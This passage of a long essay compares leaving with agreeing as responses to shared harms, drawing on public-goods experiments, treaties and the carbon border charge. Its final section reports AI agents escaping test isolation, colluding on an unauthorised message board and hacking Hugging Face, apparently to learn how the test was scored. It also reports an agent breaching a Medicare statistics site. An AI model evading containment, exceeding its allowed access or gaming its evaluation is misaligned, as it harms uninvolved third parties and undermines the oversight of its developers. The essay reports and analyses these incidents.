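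Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 players in seven European laboratories. In five of the laboratories, more than three-quarters of the players ended up in the community with sanctions, where they contributed and earned significantly more than players outside it. The results were weaker in Oxford and Warsaw, where earnings were not reliably higher with sanctions. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of players chose sanctions in the last round. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against assuming that the result holds in other cultures. They kept the original group size and cost of punishment, so the result might change if punishing cost more.

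These players could move freely, saw what both communities were earning and could choose again every round, which is close to what Tiebout assumed. There were also no spillovers, as he assumed, because each pot paid out only to its own community. Suppose instead that both pots paid out equally to all 12 players. If 11 players in the community with sanctions contributed everything, each would earn 49. A twelfth who stayed outside and kept her tokens would earn 69, but only 52 if she joined and contributed. In the game Gürerk and colleagues ran, she would earn only 40 outside. With the spillover, players would have a reason to leave the community that contributes, much as countries leave the treaty in Barrett's model, and its members could not punish them once they had gone.

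Robbett (2014), in *Local Institutions and the Dynamics of Community Sorting*, let players who wanted different amounts of a public good move freely between communities. When every resident of a community had to pay the same tax, players sorted themselves into stable communities of people with similar wants, but these communities often failed to provide the amount that suited their members best. When residents could vote on the tax as well as move, each community settled on the most efficient level for its members. This weakens the idea that how a group votes hardly matters once leaving is easy, since voting mattered here even without spillovers between communities.

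Leaving worked less well when Robbett made contributions voluntary in *Community dynamics in the lab*. When crowding reduced what each resident got from the public good, players who valued it little kept following those who valued it a lot. The high contributors could leave a community but couldn't stop the others from joining their new one. A real town might prevent this with zoning or an entry fee, if the law lets it turn people away.

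### Projects that help or harm the neighbours

Engel and Rockenbach (2009), in *We Are Not Alone*, had players contribute to a public good that helped, harmed or did not affect a group of bystanders. Players contributed less both when the public good helped bystanders and when it harmed them, if they risked ending up worse off than the bystanders. They may have disliked falling behind more than doing harm, since they held back even when contributing helped the bystanders. A different version of the paper, also called *We are not alone*, reports that the effects on bystanders made almost no difference to contributions unless the players had agreed on a norm for how much to contribute.

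In another experiment, players cut their contributions to a project by nearly half when it harmed people downstream. But when players took turns benefiting most from the project, they repaid each other's favours, and the harm to outsiders reduced their contributions only slightly. A group whose members cooperate well can therefore do more harm to its neighbours.

People can also neglect outsiders by spending money on their own group when it would do more good shared with everyone. In *Only for my own neighborhood?* (Blackwell and McKee, 2003), players could contribute to a good for a small group or to a good for everybody. They gave more to the larger good when it offered better returns, which counts against a fixed loyalty to the small group. However, *Is There a Bias Toward Contributing to Local Public Goods?* (Blackwell and McKee, 2010) compared players in the United States, Russia and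 Kazakhstan and found that those in all three countries gave significantly more to the small group.

Student volunteers may not behave like other people. Members of the general public in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States have faced a similar choice between a local group and one that included foreigners. Those with more international ties gave relatively more to the worldwide group, as did people in more globalised countries. This is mildly hopeful for cooperation on global problems, but people who already trust foreigners may be more likely to form international ties.

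Punishment, which worked well for Gürerk and colleagues, works less well when local groups are part of a larger one. In *Cooperation, punishment, and group change in multilevel public goods experiments*, Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2024) placed two local groups inside a global group and let players contribute to either level. Punishment raised cooperation only if the players had already practised with a single-group public good. One possible reason is that players disagree about what deserves punishment, since someone who contributes to the local good is generous to her own group but a free rider to the rest of the global group.

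### Losses that nobody can leave

In the games so far, a player who contributes nothing at least keeps her own tokens. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game in which players could lose those too. The experimenters put students in groups of six, gave each €40 and let them pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If a group had paid in €120 by the end, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability they knew from the start. Nobody could leave or protect her own money separately, so residual exposure was 1.

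If the players split the target equally, each pays €20 and keeps €20. The table compares this with what a player could expect to keep if nobody paid.

| Chance of losing everything | Kept if all pay an equal share | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 per cent risk, missing the target was the sensible choice, and at 50 per cent paying was worth no more on average than doing nothing. So only the groups facing a 90 per cent risk show whether people will prevent a disaster that is clearly worth preventing. Half of those groups reached the target, and the others narrowly missed it. A known target helps because it can make free riding risky for the person who does it. At a 90 per cent risk, if the other five players have paid €100 between them, the sixth can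 keep €20 for certain by paying the last €20. If she pays nothing, she can expect to keep only €4 on average.

Scott Barrett, who built the treaty model, and Astrid Dannenberg reported in 2012 that cooperation survived uncertainty about the size of a loss but collapsed when the threshold for triggering it was uncertain. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a follow-up in which Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty. Ten players could each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each player, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15.

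With a threshold of 150, even a group that bought all 100 cheap chips needed 50 dear ones. When the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of width W, one more chip within that range cut the chance of the loss by about 1/W. To the person who bought it, the chip was therefore worth about

15/W + 0.05

euros. It was worth the same to each of the other nine players.

| Threshold | Worth of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
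|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

A selfish player would pay €1 for an expensive chip only if the range were narrower than about 16, and the results change at about that width. Yet in every row another chip was worth at least €2 to the group, so the group would have gained from an agreement to buy enough chips for complete safety. The players could make proposals and pledges before buying, but these were not binding.

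Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information halfway through could help a group reach the threshold. As in Milinski's experiment, groups of six played ten rounds. Each player had $40, and a group that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of its remaining money. When the players knew that the threshold was $120, nine of ten groups reached it. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, groups paid in $101 on average and only three of ten reached $120.

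Free riding explains little of this. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a group acting as one would have paid only about $107, because complete safety would have cost all its money. Purely selfish players would have paid about $11. The groups came so close to the best joint plan that a binding agreement would have helped them very little.

The groups that received a precise warning are better evidence that agreement matters. After five rounds, Hurlstone and colleagues told them that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Contributions rose to $124 on average, and seven of ten groups reached $120, although with so few groups the improvement over those without a warning could be due to chance. To be certain of avoiding the loss, a group had to contribute $132, or $22 a player, and only two groups paid that much. A group that paid the average still had about a one in three chance of losing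 most of its money, when about $1.30 more from each player would have removed the risk. A vaguer warning, which gave a range of $84 to $156, made little difference.

In all these games, one player's high contribution can make up for another's low one. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, compared this arrangement with a weakest-link game. An uncertain threshold was especially damaging in the weakest-link game, because nobody could compensate for one low contribution. The working-paper version, *All It Takes Is One* (2021), reports that uncertainty did not affect contributions when they added up. That is hard to reconcile with the collapse that Barrett and Dannenberg found, so the effect of uncertainty in additive games probably depends on the costs and ranges the experimenter chooses. The weakest-link result is more relevant to dangers that any one careless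 actor can set off.

In *All It Takes Is One*, non-binding pledges improved a group's chances of avoiding the loss under both rules, and helped most under the weakest-link rule. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a similar result by Tavoni and colleagues, whose games began with three rounds in which three poor players had to pay the maximum and three rich players paid nothing. Many more groups avoided the loss when players could later announce what they meant to give, because the rich players could promise to make up the difference and the poor ones believed them. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, an even simpler form of communication also succeeded in groups of 3, 7 and 11. Voice can therefore partly replace exit where leaving is impossible, at least when there are few enough players to notice each other's promises.

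Smaller groups may also help. The political economist Elinor Ostrom argued that many groups acting at different levels could tackle climate change without waiting for a global treaty. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* tested this with nine players, in either one group or three groups of three. The results favoured her approach. But all nine players always shared one target of €180 and a 90 per cent risk of losing their money, so dividing them into groups did not let anyone escape that risk.

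The losses in all these experiments were small. Players in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment took home about $20 on average, half of it for turning up, and nobody could lose their own money. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but would also make holding out more profitable. Groups of six or ten may be a fair model of a few large countries or companies that can cause most of a harm, but they are a poor model of a population so large that one person's contribution makes no visible difference.

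### What an experiment on exit and spillovers would need

None of these experiments lets a player leave a group and still suffer some of the harm it causes, and no other published experiment seems to either. The claim that leaving cannot replace agreement under those conditions therefore seems not to have been tested directly. The indirect evidence fits the claim, since players who could move did well when a group's actions affected only its members, and players who faced a shared loss they could not escape often failed to prevent it. But these games also had different rules and payoffs, so whether players could escape the harm may not explain the difference in results.

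A small change to Milinski's game would test how shared losses affect the decision to leave. After five rounds, a player who has paid her equal share has €30 left. Suppose she may then pay €4 to leave the group and stop contributing. If the group misses its target, her risk of losing her remaining money is s times the usual 90 per cent. If she expects the group to fail, she can expect to keep €3 by staying and paying nothing more. By leaving, she can expect to keep €26 if s is 0, €14.30 if s is 0.5 and €2.60 if s is 1, because the fee then does not reduce her risk.

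The experimenter could also let players pay for a vote on making contributions compulsory. If leaving can replace agreement only when leavers escape the harm, few players should pay for the vote when s is 0 and escape is complete, and more should pay as s rises. If as many pay when s is 0 as when it is high, they must want compulsory contributions for some other reason, such as fairness to the people who stay.

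## The record of treaties on harms that no country can leave

Outside the laboratory, a government that refuses or quits a treaty on a worldwide danger still suffers the harm. On 27 January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015. It no longer has to set an emissions target under the treaty, but it faces the same warming as before.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) lists a stable climate, the eradication of disease and a low risk of world war as global public goods. Governments have tried to secure all three, and to protect the ozone layer, with very different results. Much of the difference seems to depend on what a country could gain by not taking part.

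Suppose a treaty's obligations would cost a country c, and its own effort would bring it a benefit of b. It gets most of the benefit of other countries' efforts whether it joins or not. Let t be the trade and other advantages it would lose by staying outside, and p any payment for joining. A self-interested government joins if

b + t + p > c

With a global public bad, b is usually small because most of the benefit of one country's effort goes to other countries. Barrett's model treaty had neither t nor p, and it kept only three members.

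| Danger | What a country could gain by staying outside | What other countries did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Cheap chemicals and a chance to sell them | Banned trade with outsiders and paid poorer members |
| Smallpox | Money and staff for other diseases | Supplied vaccine, experts and funds |
| Climate change | Cheap fossil fuel | Offered some finance, with no penalty for refusing |
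| Nuclear weapons | Freedom to build a bomb | Withheld technology, offered protection, imposed sanctions |

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and propelled most aerosol sprays. They drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first committed richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required all members to stop using them. A country outside the treaty could have kept using cheap CFCs, and factories might have moved there to supply the rest of the world.

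The treaty's trade rules, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, closed off that opportunity. Members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. The original version, which UNEP also publishes, applied the export ban only to developing countries. The rules also provide for bans on products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. An outsider therefore lost more suppliers and customers each time another country joined. This worked against the effect in Barrett's model, where each new member makes it more tempting to leave.

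Poorer countries had done little to damage the ozone layer and had a strong case for refusing to pay for its repair. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join without funding. In 1990 the members set up a fund to cover the added cost of switching to other chemicals. They promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since paid in more than $4 billion.

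It is hard to separate the effect of the trade bans from that of the money, because both began at about the same time. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, also joined in 1992. The treaty was also unusually cheap to obey. A 1988 US government study estimated that it would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long term and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, even if no other country acted. For the biggest user of CFCs, the benefit from its own action (b) was far larger than the cost (c).

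Every country eventually joined the ozone treaty, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes, and none has left. According to Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) credits international commitment with taking 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances out of use. The size of the ozone hole is a poor yearly measure of success because it also depends on the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because an unusually strong polar vortex prolonged the ozone losses, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The amount of chlorine from these substances high above Antarctica is a steadier measure, and Techno-Science's *Das Ozonloch wird größer* reports that it is about a third below its peak.

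Treaty membership did not guarantee compliance. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose after 2012 although every country had reported ending production. Scientists traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again by 2019, after the finding became public and China's government acted against illegal producers.

### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about three in ten people it infected, and one traveller could carry it to a country that had been free of it for decades. In 1972 a pilgrim brought it from Iraq to Yugoslavia, which had not had a case since 1930. The outbreak infected 175 people and killed 35, and the authorities vaccinated about 18 million.

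Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem in Hirshleifer's sense, because however well a country protected itself, it had to keep paying for vaccination and border checks until the last infected country was free of the disease. The United States was spending well over $100 million a year on these measures in the late 1960s. The eradication campaign, which the World Health Organization intensified in 1967, cost about $300 million in total over more than a decade.

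An infected country gained little by staying outside, since its own people were dying of the disease, but it might have more urgent uses for its doctors. Ethiopia's government was more worried about malaria and hesitated to join until it was offered outside money. Richer countries had good reason to provide money but were slow to do so, and infected countries paid about two-thirds of the cost themselves.

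The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The following year the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a photographer who worked in the same building. Most laboratories then destroyed their samples or gave them up, and the only two official stocks are now in the United States and Russia. Governments eradicated the disease and reduced the stocks without needing to threaten one another with trade bans.

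### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions limits for richer countries. The United States signed but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, emitted far more than its limit allowed and announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Its environment minister said staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on other countries' emissions permits. A member that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next round, but could avoid this by refusing a new limit or leaving.

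The economist William Nordhaus has long argued that the Kyoto Protocol failed because countries faced no penalty for refusing it. IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014), a report of a lecture he gave at the Austrian research institute, describes countries dropping out one by one as cutting emissions became costly, though only Canada formally withdrew. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he writes that Kyoto "died a quiet death" at the end of 2012. A second round of limits ran until 2020, but Japan, Russia, Canada and the United States took no part. The treaty still exists but has no current targets.

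The Paris Agreement requires much less. Each country sets its own target, must report on its progress and faces no penalty for missing it, so c is roughly whatever the government chooses. Nearly every country joined. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in 2026. In January 2026 its government said that it would also leave the older convention on which the agreement rests. The other members did not follow. This counts against the fear that one departure will cause a general collapse, but other governments had little to gain by leaving an agreement that requires so little.

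World emissions from fossil fuels were still rising in 2025. Projections of future warming have come down since the Paris Agreement was adopted in 2015, but cheaper solar panels and batteries may explain that just as well as the agreement does.

### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposes a club whose members would each impose at least an agreed price on carbon emissions, by a tax or by selling permits, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff rate would be the same for shirts as for carbon-intensive goods such as steel, because the tariff is meant to make non-members join.

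In Nordhaus's model without a climate club, a government that considers only its own country sets a carbon price of θγ, where θ is the country's share of world output and γ is the damage that a tonne of carbon dioxide does to the whole world. Given the actual sizes of the world's economies, he estimates that the average price would be about 12 per cent of the efficient price.

One example is the United States when the carbon price is $25 a tonne and all the other high-income countries have already joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

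| Tariff on non-members | Net benefit if it joins | Net benefit if it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Joining adds 11.6 to the United States' abatement costs and saves it only 3.4 in climate damage, so without a tariff it stays out. The tariff makes t equal to 52.3. Only 15.6 of this is the loss that other countries' tariffs would inflict on the United States, and the other 36.7 is what it would gain by taxing imports from countries still outside, since Nordhaus assumes that a small tariff makes the importing country richer at the exporters' expense. This gain shrinks as more countries join. Even so, in a separate calculation with a 2 per cent tariff, leaving a club of all other countries would cost the United States $10 billion a year.

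Nordhaus then tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 regions. No region joined when the tariff was zero. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, the club achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gains with a tariff of 5 per cent. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. At mid-range tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target, because many regions stayed out.

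The club weakens at high carbon prices because joining becomes more expensive while the loss from a given tariff stays the same. Nordhaus sets the carbon price equal to the damage that emissions do. Suppose a country would charge a tenth of that price by itself. Joining then raises its price from $2.50 to $25 when the damage is $25 a tonne, and from $10 to $100 when the damage is $100. The cost of such an increase rises faster than the price, so a tariff large enough to make a country join when the harm is moderate can be too small when the harm is severe.

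As a test, Nordhaus started the model with Kyoto's original members and no tariff, and every run collapsed to no cooperation. This is limited confirmation, because the model's governments care only about their national economic interest. The real Kyoto coalition lasted longer than the modeled one, and most members that stayed bound by their targets met them. The model also assumes that countries rewrite trade law to allow the tariffs and that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus warns that the danger to open trade is serious, and he presents the club as an extended example, not a treaty ready to sign.

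### Europe's charge on imported carbon

The closest existing measure is the European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism, which took full effect on 1 January 2026. It covers iron and steel, cement, fertilisers, aluminium, electricity and hydrogen. Importers must hand in one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods, but may deduct any carbon price the producer has paid abroad. Certificates for the first quarter of 2026 cost €75.36 each, according to Crowell & Moring's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026).

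If a foreign government charges its steelmakers €30 a tonne, the importer owes about €45 instead of €75, and that government keeps the €30. So a country that sells a lot of steel to Europe has a reason to price carbon itself. However, the EU charge depends on the carbon emitted in making the goods, not on membership of any agreement, so American steel would face the same charge if the United States rejoined the Paris Agreement.

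Nordhaus doubted that duties on the carbon emitted in making imports would persuade many governments. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so such a duty barely affects its coal-fired power stations. The EU adopted its carbon charge mainly to stop its own industries from moving to countries with looser rules, and the charge may do that well without changing any other country's climate policy. Turkey has passed a law to create its own carbon market, partly because of the EU charge, but it is too early to know how many other countries will do the same.

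Importers have not yet paid anything under the EU's carbon border charge. Certificates go on sale in February 2027, importers must hand in the first ones by 30 September, and a deduction for free allowances keeps the charge small in the early years. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports* reports that on 1 December 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to add 417 manufactured goods from 2028. The change is expected to raise the value of imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion a year, according to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*. The Parliament and the Council must still formally adopt the deal. Nordhaus assumed there would be no retaliation, but it is a real possibility, since *The CBAM Definitive Phase* (Delsuax, 2026) reports that some trading partners regard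 the charge as protectionist.

### Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states with nuclear weapons. All other members give up the right to build them, in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise from the five to pursue disarmament. A country outside the treaty keeps the right to build nuclear weapons, which some governments value far more than cheap refrigerants. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

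Any member may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". North Korea joined in 1985 and gave notice in March 1993, when inspectors were asking for access to suspect sites. It suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003 it declared that only one day's notice remained and left. It tested its first bomb in 2006. The other members have never agreed whether the departure was valid, and years of United Nations sanctions have not reversed it.

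North Korea still faced the danger of nuclear war after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Leaving may well have made an invasion less likely, which was probably the aim, but it also exposed South Korea and Japan, which had stayed in the treaty, to a new threat. The treaty allowed one government to make this choice, and its neighbours could not escape the consequences by keeping their own promises.

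Pressure has worked on countries that depended more on others. South Korea was secretly working towards a bomb in the early 1970s. It ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, under pressure from the United States, which protected it, and from Canada, which was selling it a reactor. Most members, though, never seem to have wanted a bomb, so they gave up very little by joining, and in return inspectors could check that their neighbours weren't building one.

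### A duty that outlasts the treaty

A government that leaves a treaty escapes the duties the treaty created, but it still has duties under customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. One such rule requires a state to take care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states.

The rule goes back to a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration, and in decisions of 1938 and 1941 a tribunal awarded damages and set limits on the smelter's emissions. The tribunal had few international cases to draw on, so it used disputes between American states, including Georgia's case against the smelters in Tennessee. It held that no state may allow fumes from its territory to cause serious injury in another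 when clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury, a test that was manageable for one smelter in one valley.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that the duty to prevent significant harm covers greenhouse gases and binds every state, whether or not it belongs to the climate treaties. The United Nations General Assembly had requested the advisory opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The Court said that a state must do what it reasonably can to prevent such harm, but does not break the law merely because harm occurs. A state outside the treaties may be able to satisfy the duty by cooperating as fully as the members do. If it does not cooperate to that extent, it must show that its policies are adequate. A state that breaks the duty may owe compensation if the injured country can prove a sufficiently direct link between the breach and its losses.

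So the United States could leave the Paris Agreement and still be bound by the duty. But the duty is hard to enforce, because advisory opinions are not binding and the Court can rule on a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and most countries have never given one. Even the Trail case went to arbitration only because Canada agreed.

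### Comparing so few cases

The ozone treaty had trade penalties and succeeded, while Kyoto had none and largely failed. The penalties may not explain the different results, because the two treaties also differed in many other ways. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and soon had substitutes to sell, whereas fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Smallpox, which was eradicated, infected no animals, was easy to recognise and had a cheap vaccine that kept well in hot countries. Any of these differences might matter more than a treaty's design.

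Scholars also picked these cases knowing how they turned out. Nobody can test a trade ban by applying it to one set of countries and not another, and the comparison rarely includes dangers that governments never began to negotiate over. Countries can remove a worldwide harm without punishing outsiders, as they did with smallpox, and punishment can fail, as it has with North Korea. The cases support only the narrower conclusion that voluntary consent has a poor record when staying outside is profitable, and that the record improves when other countries make staying outside less profitable or joining less expensive.

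They also provide little evidence about a sudden global catastrophe. Nordhaus excluded from his model any threshold beyond which damage becomes unlimited, and thought including one would raise different questions about how to design a treaty.

### Whether pressure on outsiders coerces them

A defender of exit can object that a country that signs to avoid losing its trade hasn't really consented. The objection is partly right. Under Buchanan and Tullock's unanimity rule, each party can veto a change and keep what it already has, so its signature is good evidence that the change doesn't harm it. A government facing a trade ban doesn't have that option, so the fact that every country signed the Montreal Protocol doesn't prove that each of them gained.

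A country that stayed outside the ozone treaty and went on making CFCs would have thinned the ozone layer over people who had never agreed to it, and refusing to trade with that country is a mild response. Article 4 also allows members to lift the trade ban for a non-member that meets the treaty's limits and supplies the data to prove it. Such a country can keep trading without signing, so the ban penalises the harm rather than the refusal to sign. The treaty's fund for poorer members resembles the compensation that Nozick thought people owe to those disadvantaged by a prohibition.

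Nordhaus's tariff does worse on the first point, since the full tariff would apply to all of a non-member's exports even if the country had met half the carbon price. He defends it by arguing that every region in the model, including those that stay outside, would prefer a club with modest carbon prices to no club, because the benefit of the members' cuts exceeds the loss from the tariffs. This holds only if the tariff is not too high. In 69 of the 600 combinations of region and rules that had a tariff, the region ended up worse off than without a club. South Africa and a group of carbon-intensive economies that Nordhaus calls Eurasia lost most often. He would exempt the poorest countries but assumes no payments to the losers.

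Outsiders also have no vote on the terms. A steelworker in India bears part of the cost of Europe's border charge but cannot vote against the legislators who set it, much like the families downwind of another town's factory. Pressure on outsiders can itself be a spillover, and the country applying it has the same reasons to neglect the people affected as with any other spillover.

The same objection applies within countries. During the last years of the smallpox campaign in South Asia, some vaccination teams broke into homes at night and vaccinated people by force. These people had not consented, though their governments had agreed to the campaign. Defenders of the teams can argue that one unvaccinated village might have kept the disease alive for everyone. That was true at the time, and it is a stronger justification than most governments have when they use force.

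The nuclear treaty is the hardest to defend, because five countries use it to deny others a weapon that they keep themselves. It also shows what can go wrong when the countries applying pressure judge the danger for themselves. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely on the claim that it had banned weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. United Nations inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme before the invasion, and American investigators found none after it.

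## Recorded AI harms to people who did not choose the system

AI systems have harmed third parties, meaning people who did not build, buy or choose to use the system that affected them. This harm is better documented than the danger that governments acted on when they invaded Iraq in 2003, which inspectors could not find. However, much of the evidence comes from the companies whose systems caused the harm.

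### When changing provider is enough

A user can often deal with a bad AI system by leaving it. If her assistant gives poor tax advice, or keeps promoting values she doesn't share, she can switch to a rival's or go back to an accountant. She won't recover what she has already lost, but she will avoid further losses, so her residual exposure is close to 0. Collina and colleagues' models of competing providers deal with harms of this kind. Insurers also find them fairly manageable. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reports that major insurers are trying out policies against losses from chatbot errors, where it is relatively easy to tell who lost money and how much.

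The same kind of error can hurt someone who isn't a user. In Tran's example, ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, falsely implicated an Australian mayor in a foreign bribery scandal. He considered suing for defamation, but the claim did not go ahead. Switching to another chatbot would not have helped him, because other people could still ask ChatGPT about him. Whether leaving solves the problem therefore depends on whom the error hurts. A patient is in an intermediate position. She may have no say in which AI system her doctor consults, but she can change doctors if she knows about it and another doctor will take her.

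### Five cases

Changing provider would not have protected the victim in any of these cases. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for others to use, and Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, makes the Claude models.

| Case | Who chose the system | Who bore the harm | What escape would have required | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, for a test | Hugging Face and its users | Not hosting data online | Help from OpenAI, tighter controls on tests |
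| Medicare statistics site, June 2026 | OpenAI, for an internal task | The Australian agency that runs it | Taking the site offline | An apology, plans for new laws |
| Three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic, for tests | The three organisations | Disconnecting their systems | Public disclosure |
| Espionage, 2025 | Attackers using Claude | About 30 targets, a few of them breached | Disconnecting their systems | Closed accounts, warnings to victims |
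| Sexual images of Taylor Swift, January 2024 | The people who made them | Swift | Having no photographs in public | Removal, later a federal law |

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack software. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. The agents got around both restrictions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Wijk and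 Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied some private data and took credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. But Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, so some of the work fell on people even further removed from OpenAI's test.

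Hugging Face would not have made the attack less likely by ceasing to buy from OpenAI. Its users could move to another host, which would protect them from the next breach at Hugging Face but not from a breach at the new host. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

A factory's smoke is usually a by-product of something worth having, so the factory and its neighbours have something to bargain over. Nobody wanted this attack, and OpenAI found that it did not even raise the agents' scores, because most already had answers that the scoring system would have accepted. But OpenAI did value testing quickly and with few safeguards, to see what the agents could do. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight,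 but OpenAI was already monitoring much of its other work and had not extended the monitoring to this test.

OpenAI therefore protected its customers better than it protected outsiders. Competition for customers could explain this, much as a town competing for residents may keep its own air clean and neglect the air downwind. But the need to measure what the agents could do without safeguards explains it at least as well, and OpenAI was also risking its own network, which the agents broke into a few days later.

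OpenAI told Hugging Face of its involvement after tracing the attack. It helped with the investigation and added Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's models for security work. OpenAI also paused some training and tightened its controls. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police. Neither company mentioned compensation in its statements.

### The Medicare site and other tests

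In June 2026, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent had first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health research institute. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

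The harm was small, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the direct effects as minor. The delay in reporting the breach was more serious. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where the message sat unread for about a day and a half. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email (*OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Information Age).

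Kwon apologised, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports his promise that OpenAI would in future notify victims immediately. Australians who objected could stop using ChatGPT, but that would not have kept the agent out of Medicare's site. The threat of losing customers might still influence the company if enough of them minded what it did to others. But this pressure is weaker than the pressure users exert on their own behalf, because each would give up a product she likes mainly to benefit strangers.

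On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, starting in April. In another incident, an agent changed a third party's database, according to *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026).

### When the user is the attacker

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims it had identified and informed the authorities. It did not name the victims, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little for anyone to check its report.

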